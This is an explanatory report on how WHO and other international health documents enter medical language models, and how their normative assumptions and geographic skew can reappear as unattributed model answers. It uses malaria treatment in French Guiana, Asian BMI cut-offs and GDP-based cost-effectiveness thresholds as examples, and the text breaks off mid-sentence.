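# Normative and geographic bias in medical language models trained on WHO and other international documents

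## How do WHO documents enter medical language models, and what would count as bias?

A medical language model is a language model adapted to answer health questions from clinicians or the public. Several developers have built such models partly from international health documents, meaning the guidelines, reports, strategies and country profiles issued by the World Health Organization (WHO), UNICEF, the World Bank, the Red Cross and similar bodies. Experts have vetted these documents, which together cover most of the world. The documents also reflect choices about which evidence to accept, which problems to put first and what a health service can reasonably do, and a model may repeat those choices as fact.

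WHO recommends six artemisinin-based combinations for adults with uncomplicated malaria caused by *Plasmodium falciparum*, the most dangerous of the malaria parasites. *Are national treatment guidelines for falciparum malaria in line with WHO recommendations*, a review of guidelines from countries without local malaria, lists all six. One is dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine, so a model that names it as a treatment for these patients has reported WHO's advice correctly.

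In French Guiana that answer could do harm. Doctors in mainland France widely use the combination, under the name artenimol–piperaquine, and the French armed forces in French Guiana adopted it in the late 2010s. *Malaria control in French Guiana* reports that it was suspended after many treatment failures were discovered. The recommended treatment there is artemether–lumefantrine, given as six doses of four tablets at set times over 60 hours. This drug is also on WHO's list, so a model that listed all six would have included the right answer without indicating which one it was.

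The local guideline (the guidance in force where the patient is) is not always right in such disagreements. Countries write different malaria guidelines partly because their pharmacies stock different drugs, but the same review warns that patients may get worse treatment if a national guideline is out of line with WHO's. A mismatch between a model's answer and local guidance is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't establish which is right.

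### What WHO publishes and where it keeps it

WHO, the health agency of the United Nations, advises its member governments, partly through guidelines that health ministries can adopt, adapt or decline. It keeps its publications in a free public archive, the Institutional Repository for Information Sharing (WHO IRIS). According to the University of Kent's guide, *International Repository for Information Sharing (IRIS)*, the archive has full texts going back to 1948 and a separate collection for each of WHO's regional offices.

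IRIS holds much more than guidelines. CORE, an index of open-access research, listed 272,201 records from the archive on its *World Health Organization* page in 2026. Recent entries included a guideline on cervical screening, a three-page weekly bulletin on respiratory viruses in the Eastern Mediterranean, a French-language kit for inspecting small water supplies, and a journal article projecting health coverage in Ethiopia. A guideline recommendation carries very different authority from a call for papers, but a developer who downloads the archive in bulk gets both as text files.

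IRIS can also contain both old and current WHO positions. WHO tells its staff that the repository includes different versions and editions of a publication, and asks them to indicate whether earlier ones should stay public. WHO's advice on HIV and breastfeeding shows why dates matter. *Consolidated guidelines on the use of antiretroviral drugs* (WHO, 2016) recommended that national or subnational authorities decide whether services would mainly support breastfeeding with HIV drugs or the avoidance of all breastfeeding. WHO (2025) has since replaced that recommendation. Where national programmes recommend replacement feeding, WHO now asks that mothers who are on treatment, with the virus suppressed, still have the choice to breastfeed. This gives mothers part of a decision that previously rested with authorities. A model trained on both texts without their dates cannot reliably identify the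 current recommendation.

### Four routes into a model

WHO text can shape a model at four points. The first is pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The second is fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The third is retrieval, when a model is given passages from documents as it answers. Finally, developers can take standards from the documents and have another language model, called a model judge, use them to score the model's answers.

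Meditron is the best-documented case of pretraining. In *MEDITRON-70B*, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining Llama-2, Meta's general-purpose model, on 48.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly all of them from biomedical papers and abstracts. The rest included about 46,000 English-language guideline documents from 16 sources. The guidelines make up 112.7 million tokens, or 0.23% of the total, divided as follows.

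| Source | Documents | Tokens (millions) | Share of guideline tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiDoc | 33,058 | 58.6 | 52% |
| NICE (UK) | 1,656 | 14.0 | 12% |
| CDC (USA) | 621 | 11.6 | 10% |
| Drugs.com | 6,548 | 7.1 | 6% |
| WHO | 223 | 5.5 | 5% |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | 49 | 2.1 | 2% |
| Ten other sources | 3,451 | 13.7 | 12% |

More than half of the "guidelines" in Meditron's training corpus are pages from WikiDoc, a crowdsourced medical reference. WHO and the Red Cross together supply about one in every 6,300 tokens of the full corpus. Their influence may be larger than that share suggests, because biomedical papers also discuss WHO recommendations, and on some subjects, such as care in a conflict zone, the Red Cross may be one of few sources in the training data. Still, describing Meditron as "trained on WHO guidelines" without giving these proportions can mislead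 readers.

For fine-tuning, the clearest example is a successor project from the same Swiss university, EPFL. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) started from 14,192 guidelines, again with 223 from WHO and 49 from the Red Cross. For each guideline, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, received the full text and wrote ten multiple-choice patient cases answerable from that document alone. After filtering, 129,800 questions remained. The wrong options had to be wrong "based strictly on the provided guideline", so a treatment recommended by another country's ministry could appear as a wrong answer. The prompt also asked for a rationale "without mentioning the guideline", so the student model is trained on WHO and Mayo Clinic positions without labels showing which is which. As a precaution against geographic bias, four clinicians with experience in global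 health, humanitarian response and other fields revised the prompts, removed US-centric phrasing, and narrowed an instruction against "outdated" treatments because it might backfire in poorer settings.

Retrieval does not change the model's training. *MEGA-RAG* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for public health questions that searches PubMed, WHO IRIS and a database of biomedical relationships, has a language model draft several answers from the results, and searches again if the drafts conflict. On 890 test questions, it reached 79% accuracy, against 67% for the same underlying model without retrieval. The test questions also came from PubMed and IRIS. The developers prevented leakage by keeping passages containing the answers out of the search pool, but the score still measures agreement with those two archives. Each answer also ends in a yes or a no. Asked whether dihydroartemisinin–piperaquine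 is a recommended malaria treatment, such a system could correctly say yes on WHO's authority, when the doctor in French Guiana would need a no. MEGA-RAG can mark an answer as contested if its drafts keep disagreeing, but a national guideline missing from the search pool cannot cause a disagreement.

WHO has used its own content in a public chatbot, S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health). It launched the chatbot in April 2024 as a "digital health promoter prototype" that could discuss subjects such as smoking and stress in eight languages (WHO, 2024). WHO's *S.A.R.A.H* page describes the system as built from "validated WHO materials" and no longer in active public deployment. *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* (Nix, 2024) reported that it ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5, with data up to September 2021. Neither account specifies whether the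 WHO materials were added through fine-tuning, retrieval or written instructions.

Grading is the least visible route because it can pull a model towards WHO's positions even when the training data contains no WHO pages, provided that developers train on the scores or use them to choose between models. In *From Knowledge to Inference*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built GlobalHealthAtlas, a dataset made from more than 35,500 WHO IRIS sources, and trained a judge that scores answers for "Consensus Alignment", among other qualities.

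### Kinds of bias, and what is merely wrong

Some factual errors involve no value judgement and affect no region more than another. For example, when someone asked S.A.R.A.H. whether the US drug regulator had approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, it replied that the drug was still in trials, although Nix notes that approval had come in January 2023. The age of the underlying model's data is enough to explain this error.

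Normative bias is a systematic tendency to present one body's values or recommendations as if no reasonable alternative existed. For example, WHO writes on its question-and-answer page *HIV/AIDS* that encouraging mothers with HIV to breastfeed exclusively "is still strongly advised". This advice depends on weighing the risk of infection against the illness that breastfeeding prevents, and the balance differs between a place where diarrhoea kills many infants and a place with clean water and affordable formula. A model that regularly presented the advice to mothers in both places as the only responsible course would show normative bias, even though it would be reporting WHO's view accurately. A firm answer alone is not evidence of normative bias. One of MEGA-RAG's sample questions is whether drinking silver-ion water prevents or treats viral infections, and the right answer is a flat no because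 there is no respectable case on the other side.

Geographic bias is a systematic difference between places in how accurate, complete or usable a model's answers are. S.A.R.A.H. could not tell a radiologist where to get a mammogram in Washington, DC, one of the best-documented cities in the world, but one local failure does not establish a systematic difference. To find geographic bias, a researcher has to ask comparable questions about many places and check the answers against what is true in each.

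Demographic bias concerns groups of people, for example when a model rates chest pain as less serious in women than in men. In principle, it is easy to separate from geographic bias by changing only the patient or only the clinic in a test case. In practice the two overlap, because a patient's name or language may lead a model to assume a country.

Representational skew is a mismatch between what a body of text contains and the people, places or practices it is used to represent. It is a property of the text, not the model. Even severe skew may do no damage if the model learned what it needed from other text, and a model can answer badly for a region that its training data covered at length.

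### About a region, by a region, for a region

How well a corpus represents a region depends on whether one counts documents about the region, documents written by its institutions, or documents fit for use there. These counts can differ widely.

The IRIS article on Ethiopia's health coverage, for example, estimates that the country will reach about 64.7% on an index of essential services by 2030, short of a target of 80%. A model trained on this article could discuss Ethiopian health policy rather well, but the article would not help a nurse in an Ethiopian clinic who needs the first-line drug and the dose. If a corpus held fifty such studies and no treatment guideline from the Ethiopian health ministry, a search for the word "Ethiopia" would make the country look well covered. A count of documents by Ethiopian health authorities might return zero, and so might a count of documents the nurse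 could act on.

Meditron's guideline collection comes close to this in reality. Hernández Cano and colleagues present it as covering high-resource, low-resource and volatile settings, with WHO representing the low-resource ones and the Red Cross the volatile ones. The only countries named as a source's home are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. None of the 16 guideline sources is a health ministry in Africa, Asia or Latin America, although some sources are international or mixed and may include guidance from elsewhere, and the biomedical papers in the corpus have authors in many countries. The developers explain that they needed open-access guidelines in English with a uniform layout, and they write that more standard formatting would allow broader geographic coverage.

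Local authorship does not guarantee that a document suits local conditions. French Guiana is part of France, so a tally by country would count everything French institutions publish as local to it, including any documents that reflect the wide use of artenimol–piperaquine on the mainland. A text from Geneva can also suit a place it does not mention. WHO's cervical screening guideline, for example, sets out preferred strategies for different levels of resources, so a programme manager in a poor district may find one that works.

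### What would show that the documents are the cause

Suppose a model recommends artenimol–piperaquine to a doctor in Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana. The recommendation could come from WHO's list, French prescribing habits, journal articles, a drug reference site, or a generalization from mainland France to French Guiana. The biased output would be the same in every case, so it does not show that WHO documents produced it.

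Attributing a model's bias to WHO documents requires evidence that the documents reached the model and that changing them changes its answers. Evidence that they reached the model is often unavailable. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues point out that the pretraining data are undisclosed for every major open-weight base model used in earlier medical language models, so nobody outside the companies can say how much WHO text those data contained.

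The second requires an ablation, in which developers train the model again with one ingredient left out. Both Meditron teams ran some, but the results are inconclusive. In trials on a 7-billion-parameter model, Hernández Cano and colleagues added guidelines and PubMed abstracts together, and average accuracy on four medical tests rose from 56.2% to 58.9%. Almost all of the gain came from PubMedQA, a test made from PubMed abstracts, which suggests that the abstracts were responsible. The MeditronFO team tested the effect of its guideline questions separately. Leaving them out raised the average on four multiple-choice tests by 0.5 points in the smaller model and lowered it by 0.7 in the larger, but neither change was distinguishable from noise. That experiment also removed all 16 sources at once, with WHO making up under 2% of the guidelines. The tests did not measure whether an answer suited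 a particular country, so a model's recommendations for Cayenne could change completely without affecting the averages.

A direct test would put the same questions about several countries to two copies of a model that differ only in whether they received the WHO documents, then grade the answers against each country's guideline. This is fairly easy with retrieval, because a researcher can swap the passages without changing the model. Much of the writing on the subject offers something weaker than such a test. For example, *Artificial intelligence for global health* (Pujari, Reis and colleagues, 2023), an editorial written entirely by WHO staff, cautions that language models may encode biases from their training data that undermine equity. The concern is reasonable, but the editorial contains no measurement of a model and does not single out WHO's own publications as a source of the bias.

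## What assumptions do WHO and similar documents carry?

A WHO guideline recommends what health workers or policy-makers should do, and evidence alone cannot determine what to recommend. A study can show that a new HIV test finds more infections, but whether a country should buy the test also depends on what else the money would pay for, whether people would accept the test, and who would miss out. Anyone who writes guidelines has to make such judgements.

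WHO's handbook for guideline development (2014) describes the procedure its staff should follow. To study what happens in practice, Ingold, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Going into the black box*, followed the 2019 update of WHO's guideline on HIV testing, observing 16 meetings and interviewing 13 participants. Ingold works for Unitaid, an agency that WHO hosts, which gave her access to closed meetings but may have affected what people told her. The study covers a single guideline, although interviewees who had worked on others described some of the same problems.

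### How WHO makes a guideline

A steering group of WHO staff first sets a guideline's scope by drafting its questions, each of which specifies a population, an intervention, an alternative, and the outcomes of interest. One question in the HIV update was whether services should offer self-testing in addition to existing approaches. This step already involves value judgments, because someone has to decide which problems deserve an answer. WHO receives more requests than it can meet, and a topic must generally serve a global or regional need, so a problem found in only one country is unlikely to get a guideline. Ingold and colleagues found that WHO had no organization-wide method for ranking topics. Its technical departments often received requests, and the money to carry them out, directly from donors.

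The steering group also chooses the guideline development group, usually 10 to 20 outside experts who decide on the recommendations. WHO asks for members from every region likely to use the guideline, including people who will apply it and people whose care it affects. But Ingold and colleagues found no formal, transparent process for selecting them. One WHO employee reported hearing colleagues on other guidelines rule someone out as "very difficult", but said the HIV team had not avoided likely opponents.

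Once appointed, the group ranks outcomes by importance, deciding, for example, how much weight side effects deserve relative to deaths. The ranking also limits the evidence that members later see. In the HIV update, they gave high priority to some outcomes on which the reviewers found little or no evidence, while evidence on lower-ranked outcomes never reached the discussion.

A separate team then searches for studies. WHO gives priority to randomized trials, which assign people to a treatment by chance and so make it easier to tell the treatment's effect from other differences between patients. In two of the four reviews for the HIV update, reviewers found such trials and did not look for other kinds of evidence. Half of the interviewees thought this too narrow for questions about running a public service, where a trial may show that something works without showing why, or for whom. The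 preference for trials also favours the places that run them. In 2022, researchers registered 27,133 trials in high-income countries and 294 in low-income ones, according to WHO figures quoted by the Association of Health Care Journalists in *WHO offers roadmap for making clinical trials more inclusive*. HIV is unusual in having plenty of evidence from sub-Saharan Africa, but members of the group still noted how little they had from Latin America and Asia. The preference also puts remedies with a long history but few trials at a disadvantage, including much of traditional medicine.

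The next step is to rate the evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that many guideline bodies use. It rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Five factors can lower the rating, including conflicting results, small samples, and study participants who differ from the people the guideline is for. Three factors, including a very large effect, can raise the rating of observational evidence. The rules are explicit, but applying them takes judgement, for instance about whether the results of a trial in London are likely enough to hold in Lima.

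The group also fills in an evidence-to-decision table to judge whether an effect is worth having, which certainty about the effect doesn't establish. WHO names four main influences on the strength of a recommendation: the certainty of the evidence, people's values and preferences, the balance of benefits and harms, and the resources required. The group may also consider the priority of the problem, equity and human rights, acceptability and feasibility. Values can influence the recommendation most at this step. Ingold and colleagues observed that cost, equity and acceptability weighed heavily in the HIV discussions, although the reviews had covered them least, and that members filled the gaps with their own experience. One interviewee thought that two groups could make different recommendations from the same evidence.

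Finally, the group labels each recommendation strong or conditional. A strong recommendation means the group is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms for nearly everyone the recommendation covers, so most health systems could adopt it as policy. A conditional one means the best choice may vary with the patient or the setting. If a model learns a conditional recommendation without its label, it misses WHO's warning that the advice may not suit every patient or setting.

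### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE's guidance discourages strong recommendations when the certainty of the evidence is low or very low. Alexander, Bero and colleagues (2014), in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence*, counted how often WHO made them anyway. Of 116 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012, 43 graded both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendations. These 43 contained 456 recommendations, 289 of them strong. Of the strong recommendations, 160 (55%) were based on evidence of low (95) or very low (65) certainty, so "strong" often did not mean "well proven".

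There can be good reasons for a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence. For example, a group might strongly recommend a poorly studied treatment if patients would otherwise die. *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (Alexander, Brito and colleagues, 2016) sorts the 160 cases as follows.

| Reviewers' verdict | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
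| Fits one of the exceptions that GRADE allows | 25 | 16% |
| The evidence deserved a higher rating than WHO gave it | 33 | 21% |
| A statement of good practice | 29 | 18% |
| Should have been conditional | 73 | 46% |

On this reading, WHO overstated its advice in 73 cases, about a quarter of all its strong recommendations. That is still a large share, but less than half the headline figure. National guidelines also make strong recommendations on weak evidence. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, an analysis of Irish national guidelines, found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations (64%) rested on low-certainty evidence, very low-certainty evidence or no studies. Replacing WHO's text with national text would therefore not necessarily remove the problem.

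Some interviewees in the HIV study said WHO was reluctant to issue conditional recommendations because countries may not adopt them and donors may not pay for them. If they are right, WHO may call a recommendation "strong" partly because it hopes governments will act. The WHO counts stop in 2012, and WHO has since added a handbook chapter on strong recommendations from low-quality evidence. Only a newer count could establish whether practice has changed.

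Much of WHO's advice does not go through this procedure. Gopinathan and Hoffman (2018) found that technical departments and scientific advisory committees still issued guidance outside the formal guideline process, so only some of the advice in WHO's archive is graded.

### Who sits on the groups

Figures by WHO region exist for individual guidelines. *Obesity in children and adolescents* lists the 21 members of a group on managing obesity in children. Six came from the Western Pacific, four each from Europe and the Americas, three from South-East Asia, and two each from Africa and the Eastern Mediterranean. Every region was represented, as WHO's rules require, but Europe had twice as many members as Africa.

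*Revealing disparities in representation in knowledge generation and guideline development* (Almeida, Andom and colleagues, 2024) compared where members of WHO guideline groups work with where the burden of drug-resistant tuberculosis is high. It classified the 99 members of four groups, from 2016 to 2022, by the country of their institution. Of these members, 42% worked in high-income countries, although none of the 33 countries with a high burden of the disease is high-income. Low- and lower-middle-income countries made up about 72% of the high-burden list, but 30% of the members worked in them. The imbalance was greater among researchers who wrote the kind of pooled analyses that inform these guidelines, 73% of whom worked in high-income countries.

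These numbers cover only one disease, and where a person works is only a rough guide to what they know. A Peruvian doctor employed in Boston, for example, counts as American. Almeida and colleagues also did not test whether a different group would have recommended different treatment.

WHO's own staff also have influence, since they draft the scope and choose the experts. *Gender balance in WHO panels for guidelines published from 2008 to 2018* (Bohren, Javadi and Vogel, 2019) is mainly about the share of women, but its data also show where the staff on steering groups worked. Headquarters supplied 3,035 of them, and the regional and country offices 686.

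A committee with members from many countries can still work mostly from proposals made in high-income ones, as WHO's Model List of Essential Medicines shows. Many countries base their national drug lists on it. Jenei, Glaus and Vokinger, in *WHO shapes priorities for medicines?*, found that 95 of the 166 people who had served on its expert committee since 1977 came from low- and middle-income countries. But the committee mostly considers medicines that someone has proposed, and applicants in high-income countries made 687 of the 700 proposals between 2003 and 2023. This is partly because WHO's technical departments in Geneva count as Swiss. Even without the 158 proposals from the UN system, however, applicants from poorer countries made at most 13 of the remaining 542. Cancer drugs were the largest category both among the proposals and among the medicines the committee recommended. That may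 be a sensible priority, since people in poor countries also get cancer, but applicants in high-income countries chose almost everything the committee considered.

### Funding, language and negotiation

WHO does not accept commercial money for guidelines, but governments and foundations can fund them with earmarked money, which is given for a stated purpose. According to WHO's *Drug-resistant tuberculosis treatment*, the US Agency for International Development paid for all the meetings and reviews behind the 2011 update of WHO's guidelines on the disease. This does not show that the agency influenced the advice. Ingold and colleagues saw no donor try to steer the HIV guideline group, although donors helped with the scope, observed the decisive meeting and reviewed the draft.

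Donor funding is more likely to affect which guidelines exist. A department with a willing donor can update its advice often, while others may have to wait. An interviewee in the HIV study said that WHO had recently updated its tuberculosis guidelines five or six times, and that they had lost count of the HIV updates. A corpus built from WHO guidelines will probably contain more advice, and more recent advice, about such diseases than about equally harmful ones that attract less money. A developer who used the number of documents on a disease to measure its medical importance would partly be measuring donors' interests.

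Language narrows the material further. WHO has six official languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), but it does not automatically publish every guideline in all six. It asks staff to choose translations based on who needs the advice, the budget and the timetable. The English edition often has legal priority. For example, the licence for WHO's *Strengthening countries’ capacities to adopt and adapt evidence-based guidelines* makes the English edition binding if someone other than WHO translates it. People who read only Hindi, Portuguese or Swahili depend on translations beyond the six official languages. Developers can add to the imbalance, as the Meditron team did by collecting guidelines only in English.

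On contested subjects, WHO's archive also mixes expert advice with wording that governments have negotiated. WHO's 2022 guideline on abortion care recommends full decriminalization. The programme that governments adopted at the 1994 population conference in Cairo leaves abortion law to each country, a position that states with very different laws could accept. In drug policy, governments vote on recommendations from WHO's experts. In 2019 the experts recommended removing cannabis from the most restrictive schedule of the 1961 drug convention, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs agreed in 2020 by 27 votes to 25. If a model presented that outcome as a settled scientific finding, users would not learn how close the vote was.

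Each member state has one vote in WHO's governing assembly, whereas a country's votes at the World Bank depend largely on how much of the Bank's capital it holds. The Bank also lends money, so its health reports tend to focus more on costs and returns. Yet its documents are not fully independent of WHO's. Almeida and colleagues note that some tuberculosis funding from the Bank and from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria depends on compliance with WHO guidance. A retrieval system that found the same advice in a WHO guideline and a Bank project document might therefore treat the second as confirmation of the first, even though both express a single position.

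### Body-mass index in Asia

Body-mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. WHO's international standard defines overweight as a BMI of 25 or more and obesity as 30 or more. *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk* traces the obesity cutoff to a 1993 WHO committee, which relied on mortality studies of exclusively White populations in Europe and the United States. Later research found that many people in Asia develop type 2 diabetes at a lower BMI and tend to have more body fat than White people with the same BMI.

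Several alternatives followed. The table applies them to an adult who is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 75 kilograms, a BMI of about 26.

| Standard | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off | Result at BMI 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO international | 25 | 30 | Overweight |
| WHO proposal for Asian populations, 2000 | 23 | 25 | Obese |
| WHO expert consultation, 2002 | 23 | 27.5 | Increased risk |
| Proposed for China | 24 | 28 | Overweight |
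| Indian consensus group | 23 | 25 | Obese |
| Indonesian health ministry | 25 | 27 | Overweight |

Human authors have turned the cautious conclusions of the 2002 consultation, which WHO published in 2004, into a firm rule, and they disagree about what the rule is. According to *Body Mass Index and Mortality From All Causes and Major Causes*, the experts concluded that no clear cut-offs for overweight and obesity existed for Asians. They named 23 and 27.5 as points of "increased" and "high" risk and left national definitions to governments. But *The urgency in proposing the optimal obesity cutoff value in Indonesian population* presents the two numbers as WHO's definitions of overweight and obesity in Asians, while *Obesity and Dyslipidemia in South Asians* gives the consultation's figures as 23 and 25. The second pair matches the proposal of 2000, according to *Body mass index and type 2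 diabetes in Thai adults*.

A single "Asian" standard would also create errors. *Clinical Assessment of Obesity Beyond Body Mass Index* notes that some Pacific populations have less body fat at a given BMI than Europeans do, so lower cut-offs could label healthy people there as overweight. Clinicians also do not always follow local standards. India has had its own guideline since 2009, but most of its clinicians and researchers still use the international criteria, according to *Defining and Diagnosing Obesity in India*. A model that gave an Indian doctor a BMI of 30 as the cut-off for obesity would contradict the national guideline but match the practice of many of the doctor's colleagues.

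### What a year of healthy life is worth

Health economists often measure the value of a programme by what it costs to avert one disability-adjusted life year (DALY), roughly a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. They then need a threshold above which the cost is too high. In 2001 a WHO commission on economics and health suggested basing this threshold on national income. A programme would be cost-effective if averting a DALY cost less than three times the country's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, and very cost-effective if it cost less than GDP per person.

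The rule is simple and needs no local research, but it doesn't account for what a health ministry can afford. *Economic evaluation of insulin glargine compared with human insulin for youth* (2026) gives the thresholds for two countries in 2023.

| Threshold per DALY averted | Tanzania | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Three times GDP per person | $3,674 | $7,653 |
| One times GDP per person | $1,225 | $2,551 |
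| Estimate of what existing spending achieves | $453 | $1,148 |

Suppose that a new programme in Tanzania would avert a DALY for $1,000. Under the income rule, it counts as very cost-effective. Judging by the last row, however, the health system can already avert a DALY for $453. If the ministry moved $1 million from existing services to the new programme, it would avert 1,000 DALYs but give up about 2,200, leaving the population in worse health. If the money instead came from a donor who would fund nothing else, existing services would not lose funding. Whether the programme would improve health overall therefore depends on facts about the budget that the rule leaves out.

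Marseille, Larson and colleagues (2014), in *Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions*, criticized the rule as too blunt for most decisions and poorly justified in theory. Seven WHO authors agreed with much of this in *Cost–effectiveness thresholds* (Bertram, Lauer and colleagues, 2016), warning that thresholds based on GDP were not country-specific and could lead to wrong spending decisions. They advised governments to weigh cost-effectiveness alongside affordability and feasibility. WHO-CHOICE, WHO's programme for comparing health interventions, later dropped the thresholds from its results. *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting*, which describes the change, says that the commission had intended broad categories for local consideration and that some users had mistaken them for decision rules.

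Researchers kept using GDP-based cost-effectiveness thresholds. *The Use of Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds for Evaluating Health Interventions* found them in 84% of studies from low- and middle-income countries between 2015 and 2020, up from 66% in an earlier review covering 2000 to 2015. One study in Thailand applied the limit of three times GDP per person even though the country had much lower thresholds of its own. *Comparison of Economic Evaluation Methods Across Low‐income, Middle‐income and High‐income Countries* found that, among studies that cited any threshold, 87% of those set in low- and lower-middle-income countries cited WHO's, compared with 8% of those in high-income countries.

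A model trained on this literature would probably be exposed to the old rule, attributed to WHO, much more often than to WHO's warning against it. Including recent WHO documents in the training data could correct the model, which would otherwise preserve a position that WHO's own economists have abandoned.

### The charge of epistemic injustice

Epistemic injustice is the unfair treatment of people when they make, share or receive knowledge. Almeida and colleagues use the idea to argue that the composition of guideline groups is a moral problem as well as a technical one. If a doctor in Lesotho treats drug-resistant tuberculosis every day but has little say in what counts as good treatment, she is wronged as someone with relevant knowledge, and her patients may lose its benefit.

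Advocates of decolonizing global health connect these assumptions to a longer history. According to Almeida and colleagues, Britain founded the first institutes of tropical medicine when infectious disease threatened its trade and troops, and the early international health agencies later merged into WHO. In the 1980s, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund made loans conditional on austerity, which cut public health services and left poorer countries less able to do their own research. Today, most tuberculosis research money comes from institutions in rich countries and goes preferentially to researchers there. On this view, a guideline can follow every step of the handbook and still reflect global inequality, because that inequality shapes the studies, the experts and the questions behind it.

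WHO has recommended delamanid, a drug for drug-resistant tuberculosis, only conditionally. A course cost about $1,200 in early 2024, and under GRADE, cost can count in that decision. Almeida and colleagues argue that the conditional recommendation probably delayed access in some countries. They object more generally to advice that steers poor countries towards cheaper, inferior treatment, because such advice treats current prices and budgets as fixed.

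The Tanzanian example, by contrast, supports taking cost into account. A ministry that buys an expensive drug may have to stop funding something that saves more lives, even if the guideline ignores cost. But prices can change, and WHO has sometimes acted on that belief. In 2001 it stopped using price or patents as grounds for excluding medicines from the essential list, and added 12 HIV drugs that many countries could not afford. According to Jenei and colleagues, the reasoning was that affordability should no longer be a condition for listing but a result of it. Whether to work within today's prices or press for lower ones is a political judgement, and people who live with the consequences have a strong claim to take part in it.

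The criticism is weakest on empirical evidence. Almeida and colleagues show who served on the guideline groups and argue plausibly that more members from affected countries would bring better knowledge of local conditions. They concede that patients and practitioners within one country may disagree about what matters. The four guidelines also had little direct evidence on patients' views, drawing on 16 unpublished interviews and one unpublished mixed-methods study. A more representative group might have made better guesses about what patients wanted, but it would still have had to guess at much of it.

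### WHO's answer: adapt the advice

Many countries cannot easily produce their own guidelines. *Strengthening guideline contextualization in the WHO European Region* describes WHO guidelines as especially important where this capacity is limited. Without WHO, some of these countries might import advice written for a richer country. Even Saudi Arabia, a wealthy country, had no treatment guideline of its own for rheumatoid arthritis and relied on American and European ones.

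WHO's structure also gives poorer countries a formal voice in its priorities that they lack in most research funding bodies. Member states approve the general programme and budget within which guideline work must fall, and staff from the six regional offices sit on steering groups. Governments do not vote on individual clinical recommendations. This helps to keep political bargaining out of medical advice, but it also means that an equal vote in the assembly does not ensure a country a role in interpreting the evidence.

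WHO does not expect countries to copy its advice unchanged. Its handbook requires recommendations that countries can adapt, and a formal method called GRADE-ADOLOPMENT, a blend of "adoption", "adaptation" and "development", sets out how to do this. *Methodology for the adolopment of recommendations for the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis* describes its use in Saudi Arabia. A national panel finds good existing guidelines and reuses their evidence-to-decision tables. It then checks the evidence and adds what is missing, including local information such as cost and acceptability. For each recommendation, the panel can adopt the original, change it, or write a new one. For example, it might accept WHO's estimate of how well a drug works but make a strong recommendation conditional because few local clinics can monitor the side effects.

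The method can work without a large budget. Cabaluna, in *Using the GRADE‐ADOLOPMENT framework in developing the Philippine national screening guideline recommendations*, reports that the Philippine team produced guidelines quickly despite scarce resources and varied experience, although this is the team's own assessment. Small countries can also share the task. *Adaptation of WHO COVID-19 guidelines by Caribbean countries and territories* reports that the Caribbean Public Health Agency assembled 16 nominees from seven countries and territories to adapt WHO's COVID-19 advice for its 24 members. WHO can also build variation into the original guidance, as it did with context-specific recommendations on HIV self-testing in the 2019 update.

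Adaptation takes time, though. The members of the HIV group whom Ingold and colleagues interviewed all said that countries could not keep up with the number of WHO guidelines, even for a single disease. A country may still be adapting one version when WHO publishes the next. The country's finished guideline is also a separate document, often on a health ministry's website and perhaps in a language that WHO does not use. A developer who collects only WHO's publications will miss the local decisions that WHO expected countries to add.

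## How can an institution's position become a model's unattributed answer?

This process is unusually easy to see in GlobalHealthAtlas, the dataset made from WHO's archive, because Yan and colleagues published the prompts they used to make it. Language models turned the archive's documents into 280,210 items in 17 languages, each with a question, an answer marked as correct (the key) and a short piece of reasoning. About half are multiple-choice questions, and the rest call for a brief written answer. The developers used 247,599 items to train models, 27,511 to test them and 5,100 to build the judge that marks the test, so all three sets come from the same archive.

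### From a passage to a training item

One of the published items is a question in Spanish about the highest daily sodium intake that WHO recommends for the general population. The keyed answer is 100 millimoles (mmol), or 6 grams of salt. Yan and colleagues do not print the source passage, but the item's reasoning suggests that the passage gave WHO's limit alongside some stricter targets and an intake figure for Australia and New Zealand.

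Software first converts each PDF to plain text and cuts it into passages short enough for a language model to handle. A model then writes questions from one passage at a time. When it writes a question from chapter two, for example, it would not have the date on the report's cover or a caveat that might appear in chapter six.

The model writes one question about the passage's main point. The question must make sense on its own and have "a clear and unique answer target". This requirement suits a fact, such as how tuberculosis spreads, better than a contested recommendation, because a passage that sets out two defensible policies must still yield a question with one answer.

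A second prompt is for writing the answer, and it forbids any fact or inference from outside the passage. This rule guards against invented facts, a real danger when language models write training data, but it also stops the model from correcting the passage. For example, if the model's training had included a newer sodium limit, the answer would still have to leave it out.

A third prompt produces the reasoning. For multiple-choice items, its template includes the question, the answer key and a draft of the reasoning, but not the passage. The model must explain why the key is right and every other option is wrong, and it must not contradict the key. The reasoning reads like a deduction, although the model wrote it to fit an answer already chosen.

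Presenting an institution's position without attribution can turn a debatable view into a premise. One item about diagnostic errors in primary care lists "strict adherence to clinical guidelines" as a wrong option. The explanation given is that adherence "reduces errors by standardizing care". That is often true, but a doctor can also go wrong by applying a guideline to a patient it does not fit. The original passage may have supported the claim, but the prompt required a reason for rejecting the option whether or not the passage addressed it.

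Language models then score each item from 0 to 5 for the quality of the question (Q), the quality of the answer (A), relevance to the passage (R) and overall consistency (C). The final score S depends on the format:

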